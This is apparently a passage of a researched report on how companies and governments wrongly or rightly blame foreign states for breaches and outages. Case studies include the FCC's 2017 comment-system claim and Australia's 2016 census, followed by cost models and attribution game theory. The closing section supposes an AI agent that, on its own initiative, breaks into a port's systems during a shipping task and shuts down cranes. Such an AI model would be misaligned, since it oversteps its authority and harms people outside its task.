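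A security company has an especially strong reason to present its attacker as formidable, because its customers depend on its competence. But SonicWall blamed a state only at the end of its investigation, when it should have had the most evidence, and it was working with Mandiant, a firm with long experience of tracking state hackers. According to TechRadar, the intruders "brute-forced" their way in, which normally means making a very large number of guesses until one works. Limits on repeated attempts often stop that, so there may have been an internal failure here too. No outside body has publicly confirmed the state's involvement or the cause, and the case could fit any situation except the first.

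### How often the state claim was false

| Company | Whom it blamed | What others found about the attacker | Failure at the company | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (2014 theft) | A "state-sponsored actor" | Prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers | Poor monitoring of employees' login details | State attack, probably preventable |
| Change Healthcare | A "suspected nation-state associated" actor | BlackCat, a criminal gang | No multifactor authentication on a portal | Attack, but not by a state |
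| Anthem | A "very sophisticated" attacker | Examiners had medium confidence in a foreign government | Disputed | Unclear |
| Microsoft | A group based in China | The Review Board agreed | An old signing key still in use | State attack, preventable |
| TalkTalk | A "sophisticated" attacker | Police arrested four young people | Security failings that led to a fine | Attack, but not by a state |
| Equifax | Hinted at a state | Prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military | A fix that nobody had installed | State attack, preventable |
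| SonicWall | An unnamed state | No public finding | Unclear | Unclear |

Five of the seven companies blamed a state or hinted that one was responsible. Yahoo, Microsoft and Equifax were right, as far as American investigators could establish. UnitedHealth was wrong, and SonicWall's claim remains unconfirmed. None of the seven invented an attack.

In all three cases where the state claim held up, investigators also found a failure that the company could have avoided. Yahoo's announcement didn't mention employees' login details, which mattered at least as much as Russia's involvement to anyone deciding whether to trust Yahoo with their email. Such omissions are not always deliberate, since a company may discover its own mistake only months later. But they mean that asking whether a state was responsible is often less useful than asking what the company could have prevented. Critics who focus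 only on the first question can lose the argument when the indictment arrives, as Yahoo's did, even if they were right about the company's security.

These cases, like the false alarms at the utilities, are not a random sample, because a false claim comes to light only if somebody contradicts it. UnitedHealth's claim was quickly discredited because the attacker was a ransomware gang, and such gangs publicize their attacks to pressure victims. A thief who sold the same records quietly would have had no reason to correct the company.

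The known cases can understate how often companies wrongly blame foreign states. Suppose that 100 companies blame a foreign state and 50 of them are wrong. Governments investigate state hackers for their own reasons, so the truth comes out in 20 of the 50 cases where the company is right. It comes out in only 5 of the other 50, because few people have both the evidence and a reason to speak. The public then knows the truth about 25 cases, and the accusation is false in 5 of them, or 20%, although the real figure is 50%.

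The cases here could also overstate how often companies wrongly blame state hackers, because reporters have more reason to write about a company that blamed spies for a teenager's attack than about an attribution nobody disputes. The cases also involve large firms, which attract regulators and congressional hearings that a small firm would probably escape. A successful deception would look much like the public record on SonicWall, in which the company blamed an unnamed state, published no evidence and was not contradicted. An honest statement would look the same if the company's investigators had good reasons to keep their evidence secret.

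## Governments that blamed cyberattacks for outages and breaches

In 2017, an American government agency announced a cyberattack, but its own inspector general later found no good evidence of one. Several governments have also blamed foreign enemies for power cuts that had more likely explanations.

### The FCC's comment system, 2017

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. In May 2017 it was preparing to repeal the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all content equally. The public could comment through its online system. On the evening of Sunday 7 May the comedian John Oliver asked viewers of his HBO programme, *Last Week Tonight*, to defend the rules and gave them a web address that led to the FCC's comment page. CNN (2018) reported that traffic rose by 3,116% within minutes. The system slowed so much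 that many people could not file comments, and the trouble lasted into Monday.

On Monday the FCC's chief information officer, David Bray, blamed "multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks" in a statement published by the agency (FCC, 2017). Such an attack (DDoS) floods a system with traffic from many machines so that real users cannot reach it. Bray attributed the traffic to "external actors" who, he said, were not trying to file comments. Neither he nor the agency named a foreign state.

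Bray's statement referred to "our analysis". The inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside the agency, expected to read that analysis, but none existed, according to Federal Times' *TV host, not hackers, initiated FCC system malfunction* (2018). Bray had relied on two observations, that many visits to the site had not produced a comment and that the visitors he took for automated programs, or bots, came from cloud computing companies. A crowd of real people would explain the first observation just as well, because a viewer who reloads a frozen page five times and then gives up makes five visits and files nothing. In an email, Bray added that "normal folks" could not file comments by hand less than a millisecond apart. That is true of one person, but if 2,000 people click in the same second, their requests arrive half a millisecond apart on average.

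The inspector general's report of August 2018 concluded that Oliver's viewers had probably overwhelmed a badly designed system. Traffic jumped exactly when Oliver gave out information during the programme, when the episode appeared on YouTube and when people tweeted about it. Investigators looked for signs that somebody was coordinating the traffic, such as identical requests, and found none. A week after the failure, they had asked the FBI whether it had any intelligence of an attack, and it had none (PC Gamer, *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*, 2018). They found a little odd traffic and could not entirely rule out an attempted attack, but they thought this traffic was far too small to have slowed the system measurably.

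The FCC's figures also suggest a rush of public interest. The FCC (2017) told members of Congress in July that it usually received 10,000 comments a day but had received more than 2.1 million in the five days after the programme, or about 420,000 a day. This is weaker evidence than the timing, because New York's attorney general later found that most of the comments in the proceeding were fake.

The FCC could have anticipated the rush. Someone from the programme had emailed its press office about the planned segment, but the office did not reply and the news never reached the IT staff. Tony Summerlin, a contractor who advised the IT group, told investigators that Bray was "furious" when he found out. Summerlin had also argued with Bray over the press release, objecting to the phrase "deliberate attempts by external actors".

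Staff did not handle the event as an attack, either. Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* quotes the inspector general's finding that they had not classed it as a cyber security incident, prepared any of the documents their procedures required or told the Department of Homeland Security. When two senators asked about this, the FCC replied that the FBI had agreed it was not a "significant cyber incident" under a presidential directive. On the FCC's account, then, an attack had caused the failure but was too minor for outside experts to examine. The FBI employees told investigators that nobody had brought up the directive and that the FBI does not sort attacks in that way.

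The FCC's July letters made the claim harder to check. The agency declined to describe its new defences, saying a "specific roadmap" would undermine its security. When asked for the findings of any forensic analysis, it said the investigation was still going on, but the inspector general found that nobody had analysed the event after the press release. Investigators suspected that three officials had broken the law by lying to Congress, and referred the matter to the Justice Department in December 2017. Prosecutors declined to bring charges.

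The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, said that Bray had misinformed him. The FCC (2018) published Pai's response, which quotes an exchange from the morning after the programme. Pai's chief of staff asked Bray whether many people had simply tried to comment at the same time, and Bray replied that he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders were deliberately tying up the server. The exchange is good evidence that Pai's office did not make up the story. At a Senate hearing that August, Pai said he had first assumed that Oliver's viewers were responsible, but had relied on Bray and other IT advisers, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC chair says he had to wait several months*.

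Pai's defence is stronger for the first day than for the months that followed. He had suspected the right answer and his office had asked the right question, but Bray's reply contained no data. Pai then repeated the claim in letters to Congress in June and July, and an FCC spokesman said that reports of the agency having no written analysis were "categorically false". Pai told the hearing that his staff had assured him again on 24 July that it was an attack. Senator Brian Schatz later asked, in his written *Questions for the Record* (Schatz, 2018), what questions Pai had put to his staff. Pai also had a political reason not to press them. He wanted to repeal the rules, and Senator Wyden called the story "convenient cover to ignore the voices of millions of people". After the story was discredited, Pai blamed a former employee instead of outside attackers, and pointed out that the previous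 administration had hired that employee.

Bray would have had a more ordinary motive, since his staff ran a system that turned out to have design faults. But he may have believed what he said. A friend told Gizmodo that the inspector general's office never contacted Bray, so the report lacks his own account of what he believed. The office concluded that the claim resulted "at best" from "a rush to judgment".

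This may not have been the first such claim. Gizmodo reported that Bray had earlier leaked a baseless story about a cyberattack on the FCC in 2014. According to Fortune (2018), Tom Wheeler, then the chairman, said that officials who were there and independent contractors had both denied it.

### Australia's online census, 2016

Australia's census website was attacked, but the attack was small, and the operators' own mistakes turned it into a national failure. The site stopped working on the evening of 9 August 2016, while millions of households were filling in their forms, and stayed closed for more than 40 hours. The next morning, the chief statistician, David Kalisch, said on the radio, "It was an attack, and we believe from overseas," according to the Mudgee Guardian's *Census website hacked, claims Australian Bureau of Statistics*. The New Daily's *Census fiasco* (2016) reported that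 a senior minister, Christopher Pyne, spoke of "overseas hackers".

A Senate committee later reconstructed the evening. The Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census* describes three things that went wrong in turn:

1. The filter leaked. IBM, which ran the site for the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), relied on a plan called Island Australia. During an attack, internet providers would block all traffic from abroad, since only people in Australia needed the form. IBM said that a link through Singapore had stayed open.
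2. A router lost its settings. IBM restarted its routers, which direct traffic to and from the site, but it had configured one of them wrongly. That left only the link that was full of attack traffic.
3. A monitor gave a false alarm. It assumed that each reading covered 60 seconds, but the attack had disturbed the timing. If three minutes of outgoing data appear as one minute's worth, the flow looks three times as large as it is. Staff feared that somebody was stealing census data, and the ABS closed the site.

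The committee put the attack at about 1.5 gigabits per second and thought the census site should have handled it easily. Vocus, the company whose Singapore link IBM blamed, had measured a peak of only 563 megabits per second there, which it said the industry would not consider significant. Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's adviser on cyber security, told the committee that these were "definitely small attacks". Real visitors do not explain this failure, although they did explain the one at the FCC. In the Australian Treasury's *Joint Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra* (2016), Michael McCormack, the minister in charge of the census, said that the site had received at most 150 forms per second and could take 260.

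IBM and its suppliers disagreed about who had left the gap. Nextgen, the provider that used the Singapore link, said it had applied the same settings that passed IBM's test four days earlier. The committee could not settle this, but it found other mistakes. IBM had turned down Nextgen's offer of extra DDoS protection, which it adopted after the failure. It had simulated a router failure but never switched the router off and on again, which would have exposed the fault. Island Australia also had a basic flaw, because the site's password resets depended on overseas traffic. iTnews' *Geoblocking wasn't enough to secure Census* reports that MacGibbon faulted IBM for relying on a single defence. He also faulted the ABS for not checking that IBM had done what it promised. IBM eventually paid the ABS 30 million Australian dollars in compensation, according to Lifehacker Australia's *#CensusFail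 2016*.

Kalisch's phrase "from overseas" was probably true of the traffic, but that didn't show where the attacker was. The filter was meant to block foreign traffic, so anything that came through a gap in it was likely to be foreign. When a reporter asked whether the culprit was a state or a schoolchild, MacGibbon said only that attribution was hard and that the authorities were investigating. The committee's report still described the perpetrators as unknown.

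McCormack told the same press conference that "this was not an attack, nor was it a hack", although he might have been expected to welcome a foreign culprit. DW's *Australia to probe bungled census* noted that this directly contradicted Kalisch. He probably worried that people would take "attack" to mean that somebody had stolen their answers, and a census depends on people trusting the government with that information. Blaming foreign hackers can therefore make the public less willing to hand over information. McCormack's denial of an attack was not an acceptance of blame, however. The committee complained that the responsible minister had not taken responsibility, which it said lay primarily with the government.

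### The theft of US personnel records, 2015

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen data about more than 21 million people, many of whom had gone through background checks for security clearances. The stolen data included 5.6 million people's fingerprints. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect.

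Katherine Archuleta, director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told senators that she did not believe anyone at the agency was personally responsible, and that if anyone was to blame, it was the perpetrators. But OPM's inspector general had been warning about its security for years. In November 2014 auditors reported that 11 of its major systems were running without a valid security authorisation, and recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. Archuleta resigned in July 2015, less than three weeks after her remark.

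In 2016 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a report on the breach. OPM had learned of one intruder in March 2014 and expelled him after watching him for two months, but it hadn't noticed that another had logged in with a contractor's details. The Republicans argued that basic measures, such as multifactor authentication, could have delayed or prevented the theft. Democrats on the committee objected that the report paid too little attention to the contractors' failings. Neither party's account supports Archuleta's answer. Like the Equifax and Microsoft breaches, this was a state attack that ordinary precautions would probably have stopped.

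The Obama administration never formally accused China of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) breach, although doing so might have drawn attention away from the agency. A national government that names a foreign state has to say how it will respond. Condemning the operation was also awkward because American spies would gladly have done the same. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, remarked that one had to "salute the Chinese" for it.

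### Power cuts

Russia has twice cut power in Ukraine by hacking, as The Quint notes, citing the *New York Times*, so a minister who blames a foreign state for a power cut could be right. But storms, worn equipment and operators' mistakes cause far more power cuts than hackers do. A convincing claim needs evidence that somebody interfered with the machines that failed.

Investigators in Mumbai found signs of hacking but did not show that it caused the outage. The city lost power on 12 October 2020, while Indian and Chinese troops faced each other on the disputed border. Nitin Raut, energy minister of the state of Maharashtra, suspected sabotage because of a problem with "islanding", in which a city disconnects from a failing grid and runs on its own generators. In February 2021 the American security firm Recorded Future reported that a China-linked group it called RedEcho was targeting India's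 power sector. Maharashtra's home minister, Anil Deshmukh, then cited a preliminary police report to claim that cyber sabotage had caused the outage (Firstpost, *How China-linked group RedEcho is targeting India's power grid*).

The central government disagreed. Its power minister, R. K. Singh, said two teams had investigated and attributed the outage to human error. One team had found that cyberattacks had taken place but had not connected them to the grid failure. He added that there was no evidence that the group behind the attacks was Chinese, according to BOOM. Deccan Herald's *Did China just wake us up to cyberwar* reports that investigators had found Chinese malware in systems related to the grid, but nobody was sure it had caused the outage. Recorded Future itself called the link "alleged".

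The Maharashtra and central governments, run by rival parties, each preferred the explanation that suited it. Maharashtra's ministers were accountable for the local grid, and the central government for India's defences against China. These incentives do not show who was right. The evidence favours human error, but neither government published enough for an outsider to be confident. Most likely, the intrusions were real but unrelated to the outage.

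The evidence is thinner in Turkey's case. When power cuts hit Istanbul and other places around the end of 2016, energy officials blamed cyberattacks that they traced to the United States. Relations between the two governments were poor at the time. Turkey was also having snowstorms and heavy demand for gas and electricity, which could easily explain the cuts. Even if hostile traffic did come from American computers, that would not implicate the American government. Turkey's nationwide blackout of March 2015 also prompted talk of a cyberattack. The association of European grid operators, whose network is connected to Turkey's, investigated and found that overloaded power lines had failed while others were out of service for maintenance. Nobody from outside appears to have published a similar study of the later power cuts.

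On 7 March 2019 most of Venezuela lost power, in many places for several days. President Nicolás Maduro blamed the United States, which had recognised his rival, Juan Guaidó, as president six weeks earlier. Ministers said hackers had attacked the computers controlling the Guri dam, which supplied most of the country's electricity. As evidence they cited messages Senator Marco Rubio posted soon after the blackout began, which they said showed he had known about it in advance. Many Venezuelan engineers thought a brush fire had disabled the main power lines from the dam, and that the grid could not recover because of years of poor maintenance and the loss of experienced staff. The engineers' account is much more plausible, because it also explains why the country had so many other power cuts. But outsiders could not inspect the dam's control system, so they could not confirm that a fire was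 the cause or completely rule out an attack.

When most of Pakistan, a country of about 220 million people, lost power on 23 January 2023, its energy minister, Khurram Dastgir, was more careful. He at first described an unexpected swing in frequency and voltage in the south as power stations restarted after an overnight shutdown to save fuel. A day later he said that foreign hackers might have been involved, but called the chance remote. The suggestion put a foreign enemy into the headlines at little risk to him, because nobody could prove him wrong about a remote chance. It may equally have been an honest answer to a question reporters were bound to ask. A technical fault was the better explanation from the start, and Pakistan had suffered a similar blackout two years earlier.

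### When officials do not take the excuse

Sometimes other people suggest a foreign attack and the officials responsible reject it. On the evening of 7 June 2016, the website where British voters could register for the EU referendum failed less than two hours before the deadline, which the government then extended by two days. In April 2017 a House of Commons committee said it could not rule out a foreign DDoS attack, and discussed Russia and China, though it had no direct evidence. The Cabinet Office replied that a surge in demand just before the deadline had caused the failure. The Cabinet Office was very likely right, since more than half a million people applied that day and a televised referendum debate had just finished.

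The Cabinet Office had to admit that it had not prepared for a predictable rush, but a foreign attack would have been worse for it, because people might have doubted the referendum itself. For the FCC, demand was the more embarrassing explanation, because most of the visitors in its rush opposed the chairman's plans.

Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds on 28 April 2025, and many people had reason to hope that a foreign attacker was responsible. Rumours of a cyberattack spread immediately. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said he was not ruling out any explanation, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. But the Spanish grid operator said the next day that it had found no sign of an intrusion. Spain's government and a panel of European grid experts later traced the blackout to excessive voltage, which made generators disconnect as a safeguard.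 This pushed the voltage higher and made more generators disconnect. The grid operator and the power companies then blamed each other for failing to control the voltage. An attack would have suited both, but a false claim of one would have been hard to sustain because investigators, including engineers from other countries, could compare both sides' records.

### What officials have that companies lack

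A government can classify its evidence, whereas a company that wants to hide its investigators' findings has to rely on legal privilege, which a judge may reject, as one did in Clark Hill's case. Secrecy is often justified, because publishing an intercepted message may reveal how it was intercepted, but the public cannot easily tell when a government is using secrecy to protect itself. The FCC, for example, cited security to avoid describing its defences against the attack it blamed for a failure, although an attack had not caused the failure.

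Governments may also control the investigators, whereas a company can choose its consultants but not its regulator. Maduro's government ran the dam, the electricity company and the prosecutors' office, so no domestic body with access to the evidence was likely to contradict it. Governments have much less of this control where power is divided. The FCC's inspector general worked inside the agency and still contradicted it, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned IBM and the ABS, and Maharashtra's ministers had to contend with the central government's investigators.

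Finally, governments can appeal to loyalty in a way that companies usually can't. People often support their leaders more when a foreign enemy threatens, which political scientists call the "rally round the flag" effect. The accusations in Mumbai, Turkey and Venezuela all named familiar enemies of the sort that, in Schulzke's view, people tend to blame. Officials also seldom have to worry that an insurer will use the accusation to refuse payment, though they do have to worry about how the accused state will react.

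Loyalty is hard to keep, however, if the failure continues. Venezuelans could not check the computers at Guri, but they could see that the power had gone out again. Another national blackout followed later in March 2019 and another in July, and the government blamed attacks for those too.

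## How false claims are exposed, and when they pay

Venezuela's government controlled almost all the evidence about its blackouts, but most organisations that blame foreign hackers control less. An insurer, a customer, an inspector general or the hackers themselves may hold some of it, and the truth tends to come out when one of them has a reason to speak. In the cases already described, the truth took between one day and about two years to come out, and one court case ended after more than six years without settling who was responsible.

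| Who tested the account | Case | Delay | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supposed victim | Burlington Electric | 1 day | The laptop was not connected to the grid |
| The criminals | Change Healthcare | 6 days | A ransomware gang claimed the attack |
| An outside researcher | Yahoo (2014 theft) | 6 days | InfoArmor blamed criminals, probably for a different theft |
| Federal investigators | Illinois water pump | 13 days | No evidence of an intrusion |
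| A second victim | Microsoft | About a month | The State Department spotted the intrusion |
| The Cyber Safety Review Board | Microsoft | 6 months | Microsoft withdrew its theory of how the key leaked |
| A former city manager | Oldsmar | About 2 years | There was probably no attack |
| An inspector general | FCC | 15 months | Viewers had probably overwhelmed the system |
| A court | Merck and its insurers | More than 6 years | A settlement, with no ruling on Russia's role |

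The delays run from the first claim, except that those for the State Department and the court run from the attack itself.

The people who corrected a story within a week already had the evidence and wanted others to know about it. Burlington Electric knew where its laptop was, and BlackCat wanted publicity. But a quick challenge can be wrong, as InfoArmor's probably was.

The FCC's inspector general asked the FBI about the supposed attack within about a week, but did not publish a report until August 2018. The FCC had already voted to repeal the net neutrality rules in December 2017, so the correction came too late to affect the decision the public had been trying to comment on.

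Courts are slow, and judges rule only on what a dispute requires. Merck could win without a ruling on whether Russia was responsible, and a customer who sues over a breach needs to prove that a security fix was missing but doesn't have to disprove the company's claim about where the hackers came from.

Organisations find it especially hard to hide a failure when a second victim has its own records. In a passage quoted in Rosenzweig's *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026), the Review Board found that Microsoft had not detected the theft of its "cryptographic crown jewels" by itself and had relied on a customer. If a water district blames hackers for a worn-out pump, there is no second victim whose records could be used to contradict the claim.

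### What became of the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Review Board by executive order in 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. The Microsoft review was one of three it completed. The other two covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j and the hacking group Lapsus$.

In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards. These included the Cyber Safety Review Board and the AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In its memo, the department cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*.

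The Review Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies that officials linked to China. Four Democratic senators wrote in a letter that the dismissals had "effectively terminated" that investigation (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). In February 2025 the department's deputy secretary had said that it would reinstate the Board "at the right time", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The department had still not announced any new members by late November 2026 (Hanson, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, 2026).

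The Board had weaknesses even when it had members. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it could review an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA assigned it. Some members came from industry, and Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, complained that the Board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. Still, by asking questions, the Board got Microsoft to correct a theory that the company had left uncorrected for months.

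Four large outages within six days in November 2026 revived the argument for such a body. Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several banks, and the National Security Agency's classified internal network went offline. Officials and executives said none of the outages was caused by an attack. In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a defect in its own July update, a surge in traffic and having nearly 14% of its capacity already offline. Large organisations do not always blame foreign hackers when their systems fail.

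But a denial of an attack can be as hard for outsiders to check as a claim of one. The FAA is investigating its outage together with L3Harris, a contractor that had been installing a new router at one of the two sites under suspicion. Rosenzweig called such explanations "self-serving", though "perhaps accurate". It is unclear whether the old Board would have examined the outages. Its charter defined a significant incident by the harm it did, whether or not hackers caused it, but Hanson points out that none of the Board's three reviews concerned an accident. A board that took only confirmed attacks would not have reviewed the failures of the FCC's comment system or the Illinois pump.

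Two bills in Congress would create a successor. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 17 November 2026, would set up an investigations board inside CISA. Senator Ed Markey's bill would set up an independent board that could subpoena witnesses. According to Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, this board would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The president would appoint its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would not assign legal fault, which might make companies more candid. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

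### A simple model of the decision

A manager deciding whether to blame a foreign state has to weigh a benefit now against possible harm later. The following model is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

An honest account of the failure costs the organisation H now, in lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment. The story about a foreign state costs S now. With probability q, people later discover that the organisation misled them, which costs it a further E. The manager multiplies that later cost by d, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much she cares about the future. If d is 0.9, a cost of 100 later counts as 90 today. The story pays when

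H − S > q × d × E.

Suppose H is 100, S is 60, E is 120 and d is 0.9. The story saves 40 now, and exposure would cost 108 in today's terms, so the story is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 40/108, or about 37%. If naming a state also adds an expected insurance loss of 25, the saving falls to 15 and the threshold to about 14%.

An official who expects to leave office before anyone finds out might have a d of only 0.3. Exposure then counts as 36, which is less than the 40 saved, so the official gains from the false story even if exposure is certain.

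| Who is deciding | Saved now (H − S) | Cost of exposure today (d × E) | The story pays if the chance of exposure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with no insurance at stake | 40 | 108 | Below about 37% |
| A company whose insurer may refuse to pay | 15 | 108 | Below about 14% |
| An official who will have left office | 40 | 36 | Anything up to 100% |

An independent investigator could change the first company's decision. The company expects to gain from the false story if it thinks the chance of exposure is 30%, but not if a review board raises that chance to 50%. Quick exposure is also a stronger deterrent, because a manager who expects a correction within months will probably still be there to face the consequences.

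David Bray's position at the FCC shows why the official's d can be low. He had left the agency by the time the inspector general published the report, and the chairman was free to blame him. It is not known whether Bray reasoned this way, and he may have believed what he said. Leaving office can also make exposure more likely, since former staff have less to lose by talking. Al Braithwaite was no longer Oldsmar's city manager when he told a conference that there had been no attack. Some officials are still in office when the consequences come. Katherine Archuleta resigned less than three weeks after she told senators that the hackers were to blame.

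A company's own failure can be exposed even when its attribution is correct. Yahoo correctly blamed state hackers for taking its data in 2014, but still paid a penalty when it emerged that it had known about the theft for almost two years. A company in that position has to estimate the chance that its own failure will come out, which may be much higher than the chance that somebody will clear the accused state.

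Under this model, a company might also prefer a vague claim. Suppose that calling the attackers "highly sophisticated" costs 70 now and has only a 10% chance of exposure because the phrase is hard to disprove. The expected total is 70 + 0.1 × 108, or about 81, compared with 100 for honesty. Naming a state, with the insurance loss and a 30% chance of exposure, would cost 85 + 0.3 × 108, or about 117. Under these assumptions, a company that wants to mislead people would lose less by exaggerating the attackers' skill than by naming a state.

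Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. The first is that the story saves anything. Mike Egan's warning about frightened customers implies that S could be larger than H, in which case telling the story would be a mistake however low the chance of exposure. The second is that the manager knows the truth. A manager who has convinced herself that foreign hackers were responsible will think exposure is nearly impossible, so the story will look better to her than to a liar.

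### Why silence should look suspicious

The model leaves out the option of saying nothing about the cause. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (not the security specialist Jeremiah Grossman quoted earlier) and Paul Milgrom separately showed why silence should not work if the company can prove what happened. People will assume that a company that withholds its evidence has bad news, so any company with better news has a reason to publish.

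Suppose a company's care with security before a breach can be scored from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and every company has an investigators' report that proves its score. If no company published its report, customers would assume each had the average score, 50. Any company that scored above 50 would therefore gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the silent companies scored between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the companies with the lowest scores had nothing to gain from publishing.

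If a company doesn't publish a report on its failure, customers may suspect that it was careless. It cannot remove that suspicion by lying, because it cannot fake a report that anybody can check. But customers can draw this conclusion only if they are sure that the company has such a report and could publish it. When the evidence is secret or privileged, silence doesn't show carelessness, because a careful company might also have to stay silent.

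Suppose that half of all companies cannot publish for innocent reasons, perhaps because the police have asked them to wait or because their lawyers advise every client against it, while the rest can choose. Customers will then assume that a silent company scores about 41. This is the true average for the silent group, which mixes companies of every kind with careless ones that are hiding. A company that scored 10 can therefore pass for one that scored 41 by keeping quiet. The economist Ronald Dye described this kind of partial silence in 1985.

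Most of the breach notices counted by the Identity Theft Resource Center leave out how the attack happened, so they resemble this second example much more than the first. If customers treated silence as an admission, far more companies with a respectable explanation would presumably give it. Companies may also stay silent because candor can expose them to lawsuits, even when customers would not punish them for it.

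Blaming a foreign state can give an organisation an innocent reason for withholding details. A company whose server crashed after a botched update has no obvious excuse for secrecy, but if it blames foreign spies, it can say that disclosure would help them or interfere with a secret investigation. The FCC used a version of this argument when it declined to describe its defences to Congress. Intelligence agencies have a stronger excuse, since their methods often do need protection. Readers can therefore learn more from whether an organisation shows its evidence privately to an independent investigator than from whether it publishes everything.

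### Deciding whether to accuse a real attacker

Governments also hesitate to accuse states that have attacked them. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do, to work out when a victim should accuse its attacker. In the paper's "blame game", player A decides whether to attack player B, and B then decides whether to blame A. The paper excludes cases in which B blames A while knowing that A did not attack, so its results cannot show when lying would benefit B.

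B's decision depends on whether A is "vulnerable", meaning that public blame would hurt it. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains B an amount g. Blaming one that it cannot hurt costs B an amount C, because B looks weak or suffers retaliation. Keeping quiet costs n, for instance in public anger at the government's inaction. If B cannot tell which kind of attacker it faces, it should blame A only when it thinks the probability that A is vulnerable is higher than

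(C − n) / (g + C).

With invented values of 50 for C, 30 for g and 10 for n, B should speak if that probability is above 50%. If public anger raises n to 30, the threshold falls to 25%. A victim that knows whether its attacker is vulnerable should always blame a vulnerable one, but should blame an invulnerable one only if silence would harm the victim more than speaking.

This explains why victims sometimes put up with attacks. Syria did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had bombed a nuclear facility it was building, let alone accuse Israel, because it had no good way to respond. In 2016 the United States did blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would work on Russia. Edwards and colleagues attribute the decision to mounting public pressure, which made silence more damaging.

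In the blame game of Edwards and colleagues, the victim benefits from an accusation by hurting the attacker or by looking strong. The manager in the simple model benefits because her own customers blame her less, even if the accused state never notices. The blame game does not include any failure by the victim, but it would be easy to add one. A victim with an unrepaired flaw loses more by staying silent (a higher n), because people who hear nothing about the attacker will ask about the victim's defences. Such a victim should therefore be willing to accuse a real attacker in cases where a careful victim would keep quiet. Edwards and colleagues did not examine this, and it would be worth testing against real accusations.

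The blame game allows for honest mistakes. A third party or an accident can lead B to blame an innocent A, which may give A reason to attack B. The two could then end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

### Harm before the correction

The harm a false accusation does before anyone corrects it depends partly on how readily the public supports retaliation. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) tested this with a discrete-choice experiment on 2,025 people in the United States. Participants chose between invented scenarios that differed in several details at once, which let the researchers work out how much each detail mattered.

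Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* gives a typical question, in which participants compared two scenarios and said which course of action they preferred. In one, intelligence sources were 70% certain that China had attacked the United States, and in the other they were 40% certain that the United Kingdom had. The scenarios also specified how the United States would retaliate and how likely the conflict was to escalate.

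Support for retaliation fell as certainty about who was responsible fell. Jardine and colleagues put the threshold for public support at about 60% certainty, but it depended on the suspect. At 50% certainty, people leaned more towards retaliating against China than against England. They gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than allies, who had what the researchers call a "reservoir of good will". This distinction mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

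A threshold of 60% is not very demanding. If a government's estimates were accurate and it retaliated whenever it was exactly 60% certain, it would punish the wrong country four times out of ten. The public may accept even less certainty when the accused is a familiar enemy, which supports Schulzke's view about such enemies and makes a rival a convenient choice for an official who wants to be believed.

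The experiment gave people a percentage, which they seldom get after a real attack. They usually hear that "officials believe" Russia was responsible, or that a company has suffered a "nation-state attack", and have to guess how certain the speaker is. The speaker may also be far too confident, as Bray was when he said he was 99.9% certain. He named no country, but a similar level of certainty about China would have been far above the threshold.

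The participants were also choosing between hypothetical conflicts, so they might be more cautious about a real one. The experiment did not test whether a correction would undo their support. *Responding to uncertainty*, a separate study using a survey experiment, identifies both the timing and the certainty of attribution as factors that affect support for retaliation. Timing also matters for corrections. A government can lift sanctions if the accused state turns out to be innocent, but it can't undo an attack on that state's power grid. It could launch such an attack long before an inquiry as slow as the FCC's had finished.

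## What an AI developer would gain or lose by blaming a hostile state

AI developers also have several ways to blame a foreign state for their own failures. Many AI models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs or logging in to other computers. If an agent breaks into a computer without anybody telling it to, this is a model failure, meaning harm that arises from an AI system's own behaviour or its developer's safeguards, without an outsider directing it. If a person deliberately directs the agent to break in, it is misuse, and people can blame that person. After a model failure, they can blame only the model, its developer and perhaps the customer.

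### Three stories about one break-in

Suppose a shipping company asks an AI agent to find out why its parcels are late. The agent breaks into a port's computers to look for the answer and accidentally shuts down the cranes. The agent's developer could tell any of three false stories.

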